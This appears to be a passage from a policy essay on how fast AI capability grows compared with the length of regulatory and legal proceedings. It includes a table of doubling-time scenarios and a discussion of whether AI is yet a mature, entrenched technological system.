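Suppose a measure of AI ability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months. Over a two-year proceeding, it would double six times, a 64-fold increase. If the best model could do a one-hour task when the proceeding began, the best model at the end could do a 64-hour task, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. The next table applies the same calculation to delays and proceedings from earlier cases.

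| Delay or proceeding | Length | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | 6 weeks | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Texas grid audit | About 4 months | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Two-year proceeding | 2 years | 64-fold | 4-fold |
| AT&T, from lawsuit to settlement | 7 years | About 2-million-fold | 128-fold |

This problem is worst for litigation, because a court rules on evidence about past conduct but must design a remedy for the present. It is less serious for a permit or an export licence, which an agency can refuse immediately. Legislators can also write the response in advance, for example by requiring a company to stop and submit to an inspection once a model passes a certain test. The limits on lead worked partly this way, since refiners knew the schedule before each deadline.

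The last row of the table also shows the risk of extending such a trend very far. At that pace, over a case as long as AT&T's, the length of task AI can complete would grow from one hour to more than a thousand years of full-time work. Progress has depended on rapidly growing inputs, which can't grow at the same rate forever. If the four largest spenders kept increasing their investment by 77 per cent a year from $725 billion in 2026, they would spend about $7.1 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of current annual US GDP. Test tasks are also usually tidier than real work. However, AI systems that speed up AI research could shorten the doubling time, at least for a while.

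Capability also differs from entrenchment, which depends on how many people and organisations rely on a system. Suppose AI's share of the work in some field takes ten years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, following the substitution model that fitted canals and cars. In the first two years, its share would rise to 21 per cent, while the ability of the best model would rise 64-fold. A regulator who wants to shape how people use AI therefore has more time than the capability trend suggests, but one who fears what a single new model could do has to keep up with that trend.

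### Is AI a mature system yet?

In Hughes's terms, AI has great velocity but is still acquiring mass. Its designs change every few years, and many customers can switch to another company's model without replacing any equipment. Its chips become outdated in years, while a power station lasts for decades. Legislators are still deciding who is liable when an AI agent causes damage. This suggests that AI is still in its growth phase, when Hughes thought people could shape a system most easily.

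However, AI relies on much older infrastructure, including the electricity grid and the internet, and several of its largest investors were among the world's richest companies before they built chatbots. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering could still work, because AI already has a large body of research and many people have built careers on it. Changing course will become harder as companies sign long contracts for power, build data centres and dismiss staff whom AI replaces. Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate how much early choices matter, but he still advises asking before a major investment whether it will rule out other options.

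If AI isn't yet mature, the older cases may understate how easily people can redirect it. They could still decide where data centres go, whether developers publish model weights, what agents may do without permission and who pays for the harm. But young systems are easier to shape, not necessarily easier to stop. British local governments shaped early electricity supply, for example, and electricity use kept growing.
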